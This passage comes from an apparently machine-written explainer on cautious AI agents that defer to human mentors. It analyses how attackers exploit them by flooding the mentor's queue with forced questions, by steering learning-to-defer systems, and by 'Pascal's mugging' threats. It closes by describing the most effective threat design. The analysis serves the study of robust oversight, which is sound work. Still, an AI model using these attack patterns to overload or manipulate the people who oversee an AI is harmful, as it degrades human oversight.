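All these guarantees also assume that the answers the agent sees are correct. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, relaxes this assumption for threshold rules by allowing random errors in the answers. It also corrects part of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown distributions.

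### The mentor's time runs out

The proofs' main omission is that a mentor can answer only a limited number of questions a day. In an invented example, a company's agent asks its staff 60 genuine questions a day, and the staff can answer 100. Each answer takes $5 of staff time, and each genuine question that goes unanswered costs the company $500. The staff can't tell genuine questions from those an attacker forces the agent to ask, so they choose at random which to answer.

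| Forced questions per day | Genuine questions left unanswered | Added loss per day | Added loss per forced question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0 | $200 | $5 |
| 100 | 22.5 | $11,450 | $115 |
| 300 | 43 | $21,900 | $73 |

The first 40 questions an attacker forces each day only use up the staff's spare time. Beyond that, each forced question displaces part of a genuine one, so F, the cost of a false stop, rises from $5 to more than $100. F falls again as the number of forced questions grows further, because the staff can't miss more than 60 genuine questions.

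Limiting questions from each source would help. If the company answered at most 20 questions a day from each source, an attacker with one account could waste only $100 a day and would not displace any genuine questions. An attacker with 20 accounts could still fill the queue, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get.

KWIK learning suggests another defence, in which the agent rechecks its queue after each answer and withdraws the questions it no longer needs answered. Each answer then removes at least one hypothesis, so with 1,000 hypotheses the staff give at most 999 answers, which takes ten days at 100 a day. But the agent can't act on questions while they wait, and the attacker can keep sending more. If the attacker sends 400 a day, the agent could stop 4,000 times in ten days. Slow answers therefore weaken the limit on stops, even though the limit on answers still holds.

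Ditz and colleagues list fatigue among the things that can impair a human overseer, along with poor working conditions that erode motivation. A tired mentor may approve something that a rested one would have stopped, but Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor's policy never changes.

An attacker may also profit from filling the queue. Some systems choose which of several experts should handle each case, an approach called learning to defer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) reports that an attacker can slightly alter inputs so that the system sends them to a particular expert, increasing that expert's workload and income. The attacker's gain, v, is then the extra fees. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) shows how to train such systems with far fewer questions to experts, but this doesn't limit how many questions an attacker can cause once the system is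 in use.

### A threat that costs nothing to make

An attacker can trigger a stop most easily when the agent acts on claims without evidence. Suppose a stranger tells the agent that carrying on will cause a disaster. The rule for falling back compares p × M with (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability of danger, M is the harm from carrying on if the danger is real, and F is the cost of a false stop. If the agent takes M from the stranger's claim, the stranger can always name a harm large enough to make it stop. For example, if F is $1 million and the agent thinks the claim has a one in a trillion chance of being true, a claimed harm of more than $10^18 justifies a stop.

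Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007, using the example of a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until its expected value exceeds what is in the wallet, and Pascal hands it over.

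The usual replies were meant for an agent that maximises expected value. They work differently for a pessimistic agent, because it doesn't multiply harms by probabilities.

| Reply | Agent that weighs expected costs | Pessimistic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit how bad any outcome can be | Protected if the limit times the probability is less than F | Not protected |
| Lower the probability as the claimed harm grows | Protected if the probability falls at least as fast as the harm rises | Little protection |
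| Let opposite claims cancel out | Protected if they are equally probable | Worse off |
| Ignore very improbable claims | Protected | Protected if the claim falls outside the models it keeps |

Cohen and Hutter's agent already has a limit on harm, because its reward can't fall below zero. But the mugger only has to describe a world in which carrying on leads to zero reward. If the agent keeps that world-model in its set, the worst-case reward for carrying on is zero, however improbable the model is.

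Robin Hanson suggested a version of the second reply, arguing that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so a claim to be one of them should become less credible as the number grows. This defeats astronomical threats, but an attacker can sway a pessimistic agent by threatening an ordinary disaster, which is more credible.

The third reply is that the mugger might just as well punish people who pay. This possibility offsets the threat to punish people who refuse if the agent averages over outcomes, but an agent that plans for the worst case has to count both. Carrying on and stopping might each lead to zero reward, so Y is zero and the agent calls its mentor.

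Ignoring improbable claims therefore helps most, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is designed to do this by dropping the least probable models. How well this protects the agent depends on how probability is spread across the models. If one model has a probability of 96%, a 95% pessimistic agent ignores all the others, including one with a probability of 3% that contains a threat. If 100 models each have a probability of 1%, the agent keeps 96 of them, so it will probably take a threat in one of the 100 into account.

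Protection from muggers also conflicts with the agent's purpose. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, which is valuable if the event is a catastrophe nobody thought to forbid. Let w be the initial probability of a world-model that matches the true one except that the event ends all reward. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

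1 − (1 − β)/w

where β is the degree of pessimism, such as 95%. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999999%. An agent that pessimistic has to keep every world-model with a probability above one in 100 million. A mugger whose threat seems to have a one in 10 million chance of being true can then make it stop or call its mentor.

The mentor can free the agent from a threat by carrying on. If the threatened disaster doesn't follow, the world-model behind the threat has made a false prediction, and its probability drops to zero. The agent has to defer about once for each threat of that kind, though the mugger can return with a different one. A threat of harm in the distant future takes longer to disprove, but the agent gives later rewards less weight. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a disaster 500 steps away reduces the value of carrying on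 by less than 1%, and one 100 steps away reduces it by 37%. The most effective threat is of a disaster close enough to matter but too far off for the mentor to disprove soon.
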